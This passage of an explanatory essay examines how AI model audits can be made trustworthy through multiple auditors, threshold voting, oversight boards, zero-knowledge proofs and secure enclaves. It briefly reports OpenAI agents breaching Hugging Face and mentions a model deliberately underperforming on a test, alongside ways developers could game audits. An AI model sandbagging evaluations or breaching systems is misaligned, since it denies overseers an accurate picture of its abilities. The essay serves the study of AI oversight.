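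Published tests come closest to a self-enforcing protocol. If OpenAI reports that a model told the truth about its work in 97% of cases and anyone can repeat the test, someone will probably soon expose a false figure. Relying parties don't have to know who reran the test or trust them much, because others can run it too. But the developer has to keep the tested version available, or it can blame any difference on an update.

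This works only for models and questions that the public can safely have. Nobody outside the company can rerun a test on a model that only its staff use, and publishing a full test of whether a model can design a pathogen would help people who want to make one. Brundage and colleagues also want to keep developers from gaming audit criteria. Developers could therefore publish the method and only a few examples, and let outsiders write new questions of the same kind. If OpenAI did this for the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, anyone could try them on the models it released afterwards and see whether the standard had changed.

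## Several auditors instead of one

Outsiders can rerun only the tests that a developer can safely publish. For everything else, relying parties could depend less on any single auditor by using several. Under threshold trust, a verdict is accepted only if a set number of auditors agree. Szabo's *Distributing Authorities and Verifying Their Claims* calls the idea behind this "the principle of required conspiracy", because anyone who wants a false result has to corrupt several people instead of one.

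Suppose five auditors examine a dangerous model. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. Honest auditors fail the model and corrupt ones pass it. With a single auditor, the chance of a false pass is 10%. If the model needs three passes out of five, at least three auditors must be corrupt, and the chance of that is

(10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%.

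The 10 is the number of ways to pick three corrupt auditors from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. If all five must agree, the chance falls to 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

A corrupt auditor might also block a safe model, perhaps because a rival developer is paying it to. If approval must be unanimous, one such auditor is enough, and the chance that at least one of the five is corrupt is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

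| Passes required | Chance that corrupt auditors can pass a dangerous model | Chance that corrupt auditors can block a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The three-of-five rule is the only one here that withstands any two corrupt auditors, whichever result they want. To withstand *t* corrupt auditors in this way, a rule needs at least 2*t* + 1 auditors in total.

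Cryptography can enforce such a rule by splitting a secret key, which the auditors need to sign a certificate. Suppose the key is 6. Someone picks a random curve that starts at 6, such as 6 + 2*x* + *x*², and gives the five auditors its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 9, 14, 21, 30 and 41. The first three auditors can see that their numbers rise by 5 and then by 7. On a curve of this kind the rises grow by a constant amount, here 2, so the rise before 9 was 3 and the key is 6. Any other three auditors can also work it out. Two can't, because curves of the same kind pass through their two points from every possible starting value. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps the shares from giving hints.)

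### Honest auditors who miss something

Majority voting works much less well against honest mistakes. In the earlier example, a model succeeds at a dangerous task on average once in every 100 attempts, so an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing no successes. If five honest evaluators each make 100 attempts and three passes are enough, the model gets through 26% of the time, often because evaluators who saw nothing outvote one or two who saw the danger. If all five must pass the model, it gets through only 0.7% of the time.

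One demonstrated danger should therefore be enough to stop a model from passing, however many evaluators found nothing, as long as the evaluator who found it gives the others a record they can use to reproduce it. An auditor paid by a rival would struggle to produce a repeatable failure in a safe model, so this rule avoids most of the 41% risk of blocking. Evaluators still need to vote on questions that a demonstration can't settle, such as whether a developer's monitoring is good enough.

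Dividing the audit by subject removes this protection. Brundage and colleagues expect that a lead auditor will often have to bring in specialists, since few organisations have all the necessary skills. But if five specialists each examine one risk and nobody repeats their work, a single corrupt specialist can hide a danger. Szabo's example of dividing duties in a business avoids this because the records overlap. The warehouse, the sales staff and the people who receive payments all report each transaction to the accounts department, which can then spot a delivery without a payment. Similarly, one AI auditor could count test runs from the computing bills while another counts them from the transcripts.

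### When the auditors fail together

All these figures depend on the auditors failing independently. If a single cause instead corrupts or misleads all five at once 10% of the time, the chance of a false pass is 10% under every rule in the table, the same as with one auditor.

Even a small shared cause of failure can make a false pass much more likely. If each auditor's chance of failure is still 10%, but 1 percentage point of it comes from a cause that affects all five, the chance of a false pass rises from 0.86% to 1.6% under the three-of-five rule, and from 0.001% to 1% under unanimity. Hiring more auditors who share the cause can't bring the chance of a false pass below 1%.

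AI auditors already share several possible causes of failure, beginning with their clients. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. The developers had run 68% themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards. METR, for example, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have provided access to models and free use of them. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often see a threat to independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each.

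Many evaluators also share funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the funding was more concentrated than chance would explain, and that some of it came from developers whose models the evaluators had helped to assess. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic foundation, funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents breached Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that the foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. A fall in the value of AI companies could then cut many evaluators' budgets at once, even if no donor tried to influence a finding.

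Developers and their evaluators draw on the same small group of experts. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR must compete with developers for staff. Brundage and colleagues write that many of these experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, and that excluding them all might leave too few auditors. They propose barring lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit, and letting people who recently worked for a developer do narrow technical jobs on an audit but not lead it. Family ties can matter too. METR discloses on its page about Holden Karnofsky, a former unpaid adviser, that he is married to Anthropic's president and through his spouse has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't show that he influenced METR's findings, but a reader who wanted five independent opinions would need to know about such ties at all five organisations.

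If a developer has trained its model on the questions in a well-known test, every auditor who uses that test will get the same misleading score. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep auditors' questions or train on them, and suggest that auditors plant marked data in their tests to find out later whether a developer broke that promise. Auditors who share a view of what to test can also make the same mistake. The Frontier Model Forum says its members typically assess what the model can do and then assess the safeguards, with outsiders supporting either stage. If all five auditors work within those two stages, they could all overlook a risk that falls outside them, such as managers ignoring a warning.

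The best evidence that auditors share a weakness concerns access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the companies control the terms of evaluation and that the practice relies on the goodwill of a few of them. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding independent evaluators, but that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of these evaluations. Adding evaluators doesn't help if a developer gives them all the same weakened model or the same few days to test it.

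All this is evidence that auditors are exposed to the same pressures, but nobody has measured how often they make the same mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Auditors who agree could all be correct or all be wrong, so the check should include some models in which the organisers have secretly planted faults.

### A government institute as one of the five

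A government institute is useful in a group of auditors mainly because the pressures that could compromise it differ from those on private evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that independent evaluators often have legitimacy because they have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test for. AISI does not need fees from developers or grants from the foundations that support private evaluators, but it answers to ministers, who may want AI companies to invest in their country or may be buying the companies' models.

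Whether this difference helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose a shared cause makes all four private auditors pass a dangerous model 5% of the time, and the institute passes such a model 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. Under a three-of-five rule, the four can pass the model whatever the institute finds, so the risk from the shared cause stays at 5%. If the institute has to be one of the three, that risk falls to 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. However, the institute can then block any release, which would give a government a way to punish a company. Requiring the institute to publish a reason for each refusal and letting the developer appeal would limit this power.

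A government institute is also less separate from private evaluators than it looks. METR partners with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, both governments and private evaluators may soon find it hard to verify developers' claims that they can keep control of their models. Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so government involvement did not remove the shortage of time. AISI does not offer confident assurances that a particular system is safe.

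### Judges who do not talk to each other

So far each auditor has only had to vote. Sharing a role is harder when it involves carrying out one of two outcomes, such as completing a deal or cancelling it. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010), asked whether several third parties could replace the single one in protocols like Asokan's, where Alice and Bob call for help only if something goes wrong. These "arbiters" do Judy's job, so they are judges in the sense used here. The result covers protocols with four features:

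- A judge who has cancelled an exchange never completes it later, and one who has completed it never cancels it.
- In a dispute, Alice or Bob can get the missing item only with help from enough judges, and the protocol fixes beforehand which groups are enough.
- Honest judges do not talk to each other or take each other's decisions into account.
- There is no common deadline after which every judge treats an open exchange as cancelled.

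To see what goes wrong, suppose there are five judges, and Alice and Bob each need help from three of them to complete the contract. Alice is dishonest, and judge 5 is secretly colluding with her.

1. Alice asks judges 1 and 2 to cancel, and they do.
2. She asks judges 3, 4 and 5 to complete the exchange. With their help she gets Bob's signature.
3. Bob asks all five for Alice's signature. Judges 1 and 2 refuse because they have cancelled, and judge 5 ignores him. Only judges 3 and 4 help, which is one too few.

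Four of the five judges were honest and followed the rules, but Alice has a signed contract and Bob does not.

Letting Bob succeed with only two judges would stop this attack but allow another, which requires no corrupt judge. Suppose Alice is now honest and wants to cancel. Bob delays her messages to judges 4 and 5 and gets her signature by having those two complete the exchange before the messages arrive. Alice needs three judges to help her, but only these two can, because she has already cancelled with the other three.

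Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of judges that Alice and Bob need, and let *f* be the number of judges who would help whichever of them is dishonest. Bob is safe from Alice only if *B* is at most *A* − *f*, and Alice is safe from Bob only if *A* is at most *B* − *f*. Both conditions can hold only if *f* is zero, so every judge has to be honest. Five judges are then worse than one, because if each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 41%.

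Küpçü and Lysyanskaya also considered the case where honest parties contact the judges in a chosen order. They proved that the result still holds for rules based on the number of judges, but only conjectured that it does for rules based on particular groups of judges.

A common deadline avoids the problem. In an earlier protocol by Gildas Avoine and Serge Vaudenay, Bob can ask the judges for help only before the deadline, and any honest judge who helps him sends Bob's item to Alice. Bob therefore can't get Alice's item through the judges without Alice getting his, unless every judge who helps him is corrupt. Letting the judges talk until they agree on one outcome also works. Küpçü and Lysyanskaya wanted to avoid this because the number of messages grows with the square of the number of judges, which is a serious burden on a large network of strangers. It would matter less for five auditors,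 who form only ten pairs and could meet in person.

The lesson of this theorem for AI audits is that auditors who share a role need to coordinate. The theorem is about exchanging items, so it doesn't show that five separate opinions on a model's safety are worthless. But without coordination, a developer could end two audits that were going badly and present passes from the other three auditors, who might never learn of the first two. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators currently negotiate individual contracts under strict confidentiality, and sometimes keep even the evaluator's identity secret. AI auditors can therefore be as isolated as the judges in the theorem. Their contracts should let them tell each other which model version and documents they received, and set a date after which an unfinished audit counts as no pass.

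Auditors who coordinate can also end up making the same mistake, which using several auditors is meant to prevent. For example, a confident auditor may talk the others out of a correct finding. Each auditor should therefore submit a written conclusion before seeing anyone else's.

### Who audits the auditors

Relying parties can't easily check whether auditors have kept to such rules. A regulator could check for them, but then somebody would have to check the regulator. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could accredit auditors, fine them and revoke their credentials. As a non-profit, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it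 compete with AI companies for staff.

A second auditor could repeat an audit with the same access. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so second auditors could perhaps repeat every major audit instead of a sample. But they would come from the same small pool of experts, and each developer would have to open its files twice.

The PCAOB's record is evidence that inspection finds problems nobody else would see. It inspects firms every year if they have at least 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer. Its most common measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025) and the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The 2025 figure for the Big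 Four, the largest accounting firms, comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (2026).

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | Not yet available | 8% |

The 2025 rates at the six largest firms ranged from 5% at Deloitte and Ernst & Young to 34% at BDO, with PwC at 9%, KPMG at 13% and Grant Thornton at 33%. Inspectors found faults in 66% of audits of brokerage firms, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

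The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects for their risk, so these rates don't describe the average audit. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) notes that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, counted one restatement of accounts among the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025. Still, about a quarter of the Big Four audits inspected in 2022 and 2023 had too little supporting evidence, two decades after inspections began. AI auditors work with less settled methods and nobody inspects them, so it would be surprising if they did better.

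The fall to 8% is harder to interpret. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in a year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculates that the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. He puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, so either the audits improved a great deal or the inspections became more lenient.

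Kramer suspects leniency because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB's new chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant had also all worked for Ernst & Young. Firms can challenge draft findings before the PCAOB publishes them, but the process is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone removed a finding or whether the three men recused themselves from their old firm's case. Kramer acknowledges that his explanation is speculative.

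The PCAOB also plans to inspect each firm's overall system of quality control instead of deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. That could catch a bad habit that affects hundreds of audits, but it could also make future results hard to compare with the table above. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the board has proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those systems. The SEC must still approve the board's budget for 2027, which is $350 million according to Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

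Brundage and colleagues anticipate some of these dangers. They want funding from varied sources, many directors from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments with the power to appoint and remove board members. This would make it harder for one government to replace nearly the whole board. But the United States, where most of the developers are based, would have to accept foreign influence over the body that accredits their auditors. A developer could also ignore an accreditation that its own government didn't recognise.

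Publishing draft findings alongside the final ones would be easier to arrange. If an AI auditor's failure rate fell from 20% to 8%, readers could see how many findings the board had removed and why. They still couldn't tell whether inspectors had become less thorough. To test that, the body could slip a few old audits with known faults into each year's inspections and publish how many of the faults its inspectors caught.

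## Proof in place of trust

A board that inspects auditors must itself be trusted. Cryptographers have looked for ways to remove the third party altogether, and they begin by imagining a perfect one. *The God Protocols* (Szabo, 1997) describes a deity who is on everybody's side. Everyone sends the deity their private information, and it works out the right result, returns it and reveals nothing else. No such party exists, but the description is exact enough to serve as a specification for protocols without a third party.

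### As good as an imaginary Trent

In one of Szabo's examples, Alice is selling a car and Bob wants to buy it, and they want to know whether a deal is possible without telling each other their limits. Bob would tell Trent, the trusted third party, the most he would pay, Alice would tell Trent the least she would take, and Trent would answer yes or no. A protocol that replaces Trent is secure if a cheat can achieve nothing against it that they could not also achieve against Trent. Cryptographers prove this by showing how to turn any attack on the protocol into an attack on Trent with the same effect.

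Bob can still give Trent a false price, and a protocol that is only as good as Trent can't prevent that either. It also can't make up for a badly chosen question. If an auditor asks Trent to score an AI model on a useless test, he will report an accurate but useless score.

### Computing together without him

In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson proved that a group with an honest majority can compute any function together without Trent, and each participant learns only what Trent would have told them. The simplest case is a sum. Suppose three AI developers want to know how many serious incidents they had in total, but none will reveal its own number. Each splits its number into three parts that look random, keeps one and sends one to each of the other developers. They drop the hundreds from every total, so that 104 counts as 4.

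| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A (4 incidents) | 31 | 58 | 15 |
| Developer B (7 incidents) | 62 | 20 | 25 |
| Developer C (2 incidents) | 44 | 9 | 49 |
| Announced total | 37 | 87 | 89 |

Each developer adds up the parts it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 213, so the answer is 13. Developer A has seen only one part each of B's and C's numbers, and it can't learn anything about the numbers from those parts. A and B could work out C's number by subtracting their own from 13, but they could have done the same if Trent had told them the total.

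Computers can break any calculation down into additions and multiplications. Multiplying hidden numbers takes extra messages, but Goldreich and his colleagues showed how to do it. To catch participants who announce false results, they had everyone first commit to their numbers and then attach to each message a proof that they followed the steps. If somebody quits, the honest majority can combine their shares of that participant's secret and finish the calculation, much as three of five auditors could recover a signing key.

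Without an honest majority, the participants can still keep their secrets and reject a false result, but they can't be sure of getting a result. A dishonest group can learn the result and then stop before the others learn it. With only two participants, a single cheat means there is no honest majority, which is why Alice and Bob could not exchange signatures fairly without Trent. Szabo thought this risk was often tolerable, because people can find new partners and start again but cannot take back a leaked secret. It is less tolerable in an audit, because a developer that expects a bad score has a strong reason to stop.

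Joint computation is also very slow. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that training one small image-recognition network this way, with protection against participants who cheat, could take 5 petabytes of network traffic and cost $450,000 in bandwidth fees. An audit can often avoid joint computation. If the model is the only secret, the developer can do the whole calculation alone and then prove that it did so correctly.

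### A proof-based audit, step by step

Such an audit uses two tools. A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes the model without revealing it, so the developer cannot swap in another model later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The audit then has six steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor chooses the test questions and sends them to the developer.
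3. The developer runs the model on them and works out the score.
4. The developer sends the auditor the score, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it.
5. The auditor checks the proof and signs the commitment.
6. After release, the developer proves to users that their answers come from the model the auditor signed for.

The developer must commit to a model before learning the test questions. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a developer who knew the questions first could prepare a model that scored over 99% on them and less than 30% on fresh questions of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, because the model did get that score. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly open to this attack. Their remedy is a test that is independent of both the model and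 its training data, so an auditor needs new questions, unseen by the developer, for every audit.

It may seem odd that an auditor can check a calculation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and Rusins Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product in the 1970s. Suppose the developer claims that

(1 2 / 3 4) × (5 6 / 7 8) = (19 22 / 43 50),

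where the slash separates the rows. The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and multiplies the columns of the second table by them. The rows then add up to 5 + 60 = 65 and 7 + 80 = 87. Putting these two numbers through the first table gives 65 + 2 × 87 = 239 and 3 × 65 + 4 × 87 = 543. The developer's answer should give the same pair, and it does: 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543. If the developer had written 23 instead of 22, the first figure would have been 249.

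Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and columns in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while checking the answer with random numbers takes three million. A wrong answer passes only if the random numbers hide the error. The developer must therefore fix its answer before it learns the numbers, or it could choose an error that they hide. Modern systems build on this idea and usually calculate the random numbers from a fingerprint of everything the developer has already fixed, so no checker has to be present. A zero-knowledge version also masks the tables, so the checker learns only that the results agree.

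*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system without the masking and estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights.

### What the proofs cost

ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, was an early attempt at a complete audit. The developer committed to both its training data and its model, and proved that training on that data had produced the model. It could then prove its answers to further questions, such as whether the data contained copyrighted works. An audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier, both tiny by today's standards, and each proof took about 10 milliseconds to check.

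The computation needed for such proofs has fallen quickly since then. The table shows how long it takes to prove that a language model ran correctly. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it reads and writes.

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Hides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | GPT-2 | 117 million | 599 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds | Yes |
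| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The GPT-2 figure is from *ZKTorch* (2025), which reports that an earlier system took 3,601 seconds on the same hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, and Solberg gives the figures for the other two, both from November 2026. The times are not strictly comparable, because ZKTorch ran on ordinary processors and the others ran on graphics chips (GPUs). FlashProve also has an advantage because its model uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

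Anthropic built FlashProve, which its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents mainly as a way for users to confirm which model answered them. The paper also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself.

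Proofs are affordable for a short test. Solberg prices a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so a test with 1,000 questions of that length would cost $64 and occupy one GPU for about 26 hours. Checking the proofs takes a single processor core about 19 seconds per question. Proofs for a much larger model would cost more, but still little compared with the salaries of the people who design the test.

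Long tasks are harder to prove. The longest text that Solberg reports proving has 16,384 tokens, while an AI agent that works for hours can produce far more. Agents also use tools and other computers. A proof can show that the model wrote a certain command after reading a certain reply from them, but not that the reply was genuine. A developer could make its model fail a hacking exercise by feeding it false error messages, and then prove that it failed.

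The proof may also concern a slightly different model from the one customers use. GPUs round their results in ways that depend on the order of the calculation, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. A proof needs a single right answer, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that works in whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time, and scored 81.8% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. A developer would have to offer customers the whole-number version, or explain why a result for that version also holds for the one customers use.

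Auditors need to know how much of each answer a proof covers. A Sable proof covers the complete reply, including where the model stopped. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard, but it still accepts a reply that someone has cut short. This may be enough for a user who wants to know which model is answering, but in a test for dangerous knowledge, cutting off the last paragraph could turn a failure into a pass.

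Researchers can also prove facts about how a model was trained, though this takes more computation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system that proves a decision tree, a very simple kind of model, met fairness constraints during training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to large language models. Such proofs could one day let a developer prove that it left certain material out of its training data.

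### Sealed hardware

A secure enclave offers a similar result by other means. It is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory and signs a statement of which program it ran. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit around one:

1. The enclave starts from a published program and signs a fingerprint of it. The developer and the auditor each check that this is the program they agreed on.
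2. The developer encrypts its model so that only this enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with the test.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. It signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score, and a public log records it.
5. Users later send their questions to an enclave that loads the model only if its fingerprint matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that identifies the model and its score.

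Unlike in a proof-based audit, the developer here never sees the questions. The auditor can therefore reuse them, and can test for knowledge that would be unwise to write down and send to anyone.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on Amazon's enclaves, with 500 questions from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, making it more than 100 times slower. Each token cost 21.7 times as much on ordinary processors as on a GPU, and the enclave roughly doubled that, bringing the cost to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to reduce the total overhead to about five times.

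Fitting the model into the enclave also required compressing it. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model on a GPU, partly because the GPU could also handle longer texts. The enclave can certify that the small version came from the large one, but not that the two are equally capable. A similar loss on a test of dangerous abilities would make the full model look safer than it is.

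Relying parties no longer have to trust the auditor to report the score correctly, but they have to trust the company that made the enclave. If that company signs a false statement, or someone steals its signing key and uses it to sign one, nobody can tell the false result from a real one. Relying parties also have to trust whoever holds the machine. Researchers published physical attacks on enclaves in 2025, and according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, chip maker Nvidia lists "sophisticated physical attacks" among the attacks its H100 enclave does not guard against. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon both supplied the enclave technology and ran the machines.

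A developer that hosts the audit in its own data centre would have physical control of the machine that is supposed to check it. It would be safer to put the machine somewhere neither the developer nor the auditor controls. This brings back a third party, but one with a much smaller job than Trent's. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several makers. A false score would then have to get past all of them, but a weakness in any one could leak the model.

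The choice depends on what the relying parties are willing to trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence must depend only on cryptography and remain checkable later. It recommends enclaves where those parties trust the hardware, and proofs of random samples where there is too much traffic to prove everything.

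### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof in the six-step audit establishes that a model with a certain fingerprint got a certain score on a certain test. An enclave establishes the same if its hardware is sound. Neither shows that the test measures danger. If a model refuses to answer or does badly on purpose, the proof of its low score will still be valid. Somebody still has to choose the test because, as Szabo saw in the 1990s, a protocol can replace a third party who follows a set of rules but not one who contributes knowledge or insight.

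The proof also covers only the model that the developer committed to. If the developer sells a different one, users will notice only if they ask for proofs of their answers, but they don't need to ask every time. Suppose the developer secretly uses another model for one answer in 100, and users demand proofs for one in 1,000, chosen at random after the answers arrive. Over a million answers, about ten demands will concern a substituted answer, and the chance that none does is about 0.005%. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one answer in 1,000 would add between 7% and 10% to the cost of running the model. Random checks work only if a missing proof counts as a failed one, since a developer caught in a substitution would otherwise blame the missing proof on a technical fault.

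Such checks don't cover the software around the model. A developer could serve the committed model with the tested safety filters switched off, and every proof about the model would still pass. The checks also don't help with models that only the developer's own staff use, because no outsider receives answers to check.

Material the developer never submitted is even harder to check. A proof about one model can't reveal that another model exists or that somebody deleted a log. The developer could also commit to many versions and publish only the best result. If each version of a dangerous model has an independent 10% chance of passing a test by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 versions will pass. Browsers now require certificates to be recorded in public logs. Recording every commitment the same way before the test would expose the other 19 versions, provided the developer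 can't run the same test in private first.

To rule out a hidden model, an auditor would need a complete account of the developer's computing, such as a list of every chip and what it ran. This is partly why Brundage and colleagues consider their top two assurance levels not yet achievable.

### When the developer knows more about the lock

Even the narrow statement that a proof establishes depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems, such as finding two files with the same fingerprint, are too hard for anyone to solve in practice. A developer that could find two such files could commit to a safe model and later claim that the same commitment stood for a dangerous one. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptographers believe they are because many capable people have tried and failed to solve them.

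On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that some of that confidence had been misplaced. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published, they said that researchers at each company, working independently on tests of unreleased models, had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are not new, even though nobody had announced them before. They do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) describes the affected systems only as some of the mathematical problems used to encrypt information online.

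The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't say whether any proof system for AI audits is affected. The systems differ in what they assume. zkLLM's proofs are small, at 183 kilobytes, because they use elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. Sable and FlashProve rely mainly on hash functions, which produce the fingerprints. Their proofs are much larger, at about 135 and 18 megabytes respectively, but it is some reassurance that one of the post-quantum standards also rests on hash functions, though not the same ones. Enclaves may be more exposed, because they sign their statements, and most digital signatures in use today are older kinds that the new standards are meant to replace.

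The announcement also raises a problem that changing algorithms won't remove. Published attempts to break a system are good evidence of its strength if anyone who succeeds discloses it. In an AI audit, the developer may own the best tool for finding weaknesses, and it also has a reason to keep them secret. A forged proof would look exactly like a real one. Solberg calculates that a cheat has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of getting lucky at any one step of a Sable proof. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a dishonest developer secretly knows how to break the system, a hospital should put the risk of forgery at about 1 in 1,000.

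Neither company is known to have forged anything, and both acted as an honest developer should by reporting the weaknesses to the US government and starting to move their own systems to the new standards. They plan to finish the move in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) links the findings to a warning the NSA issued days earlier. The two companies made their discoveries separately, within months of each other, which also suggests that a developer could not count on keeping one to itself for long.

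The companies are withholding their methods, which is sensible because publishing them would help attackers, but they are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. An auditor outside those discussions who holds a signed audit result from the summer of 2026 therefore can't tell whether anyone could already have forged that signature when it was made.

Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing the proof system themselves and asking for two proofs that rest on different mathematics, since a forger would have to break both. They can also give each proof an expiry date and require the developer to keep the model so that the same score can be proved again with newer cryptography. If the new proof fails, the original was probably false. The developer would have to keep old models for years, and producing two proofs would double the computation, though the amount would still be small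 for a short test.

Some proof systems themselves rely on a trusted third party. One version of ZKAudit needs secret numbers that participants generate once and then destroy, and anyone who kept them all could forge proofs. More than 75 people and groups helped generate the numbers it uses, and the system is safe if at least one of them was honest. An auditor who distrusts that arrangement can use a version that doesn't need secret numbers.

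A protocol can also rely less on hard problems and more on people. In 1988 David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård showed that if more than two-thirds of the participants are honest and each pair has a private line, they can compute any function together without assuming that any problem is hard. A mathematical discovery would not help a developer cheat such a group. Joint computation is far too slow for a large model, but a group of auditors could use it for smaller tasks, such as combining their confidential scores or drawing the test questions at random. The relying parties would have to trust that more than two-thirds of the auditors were honest.
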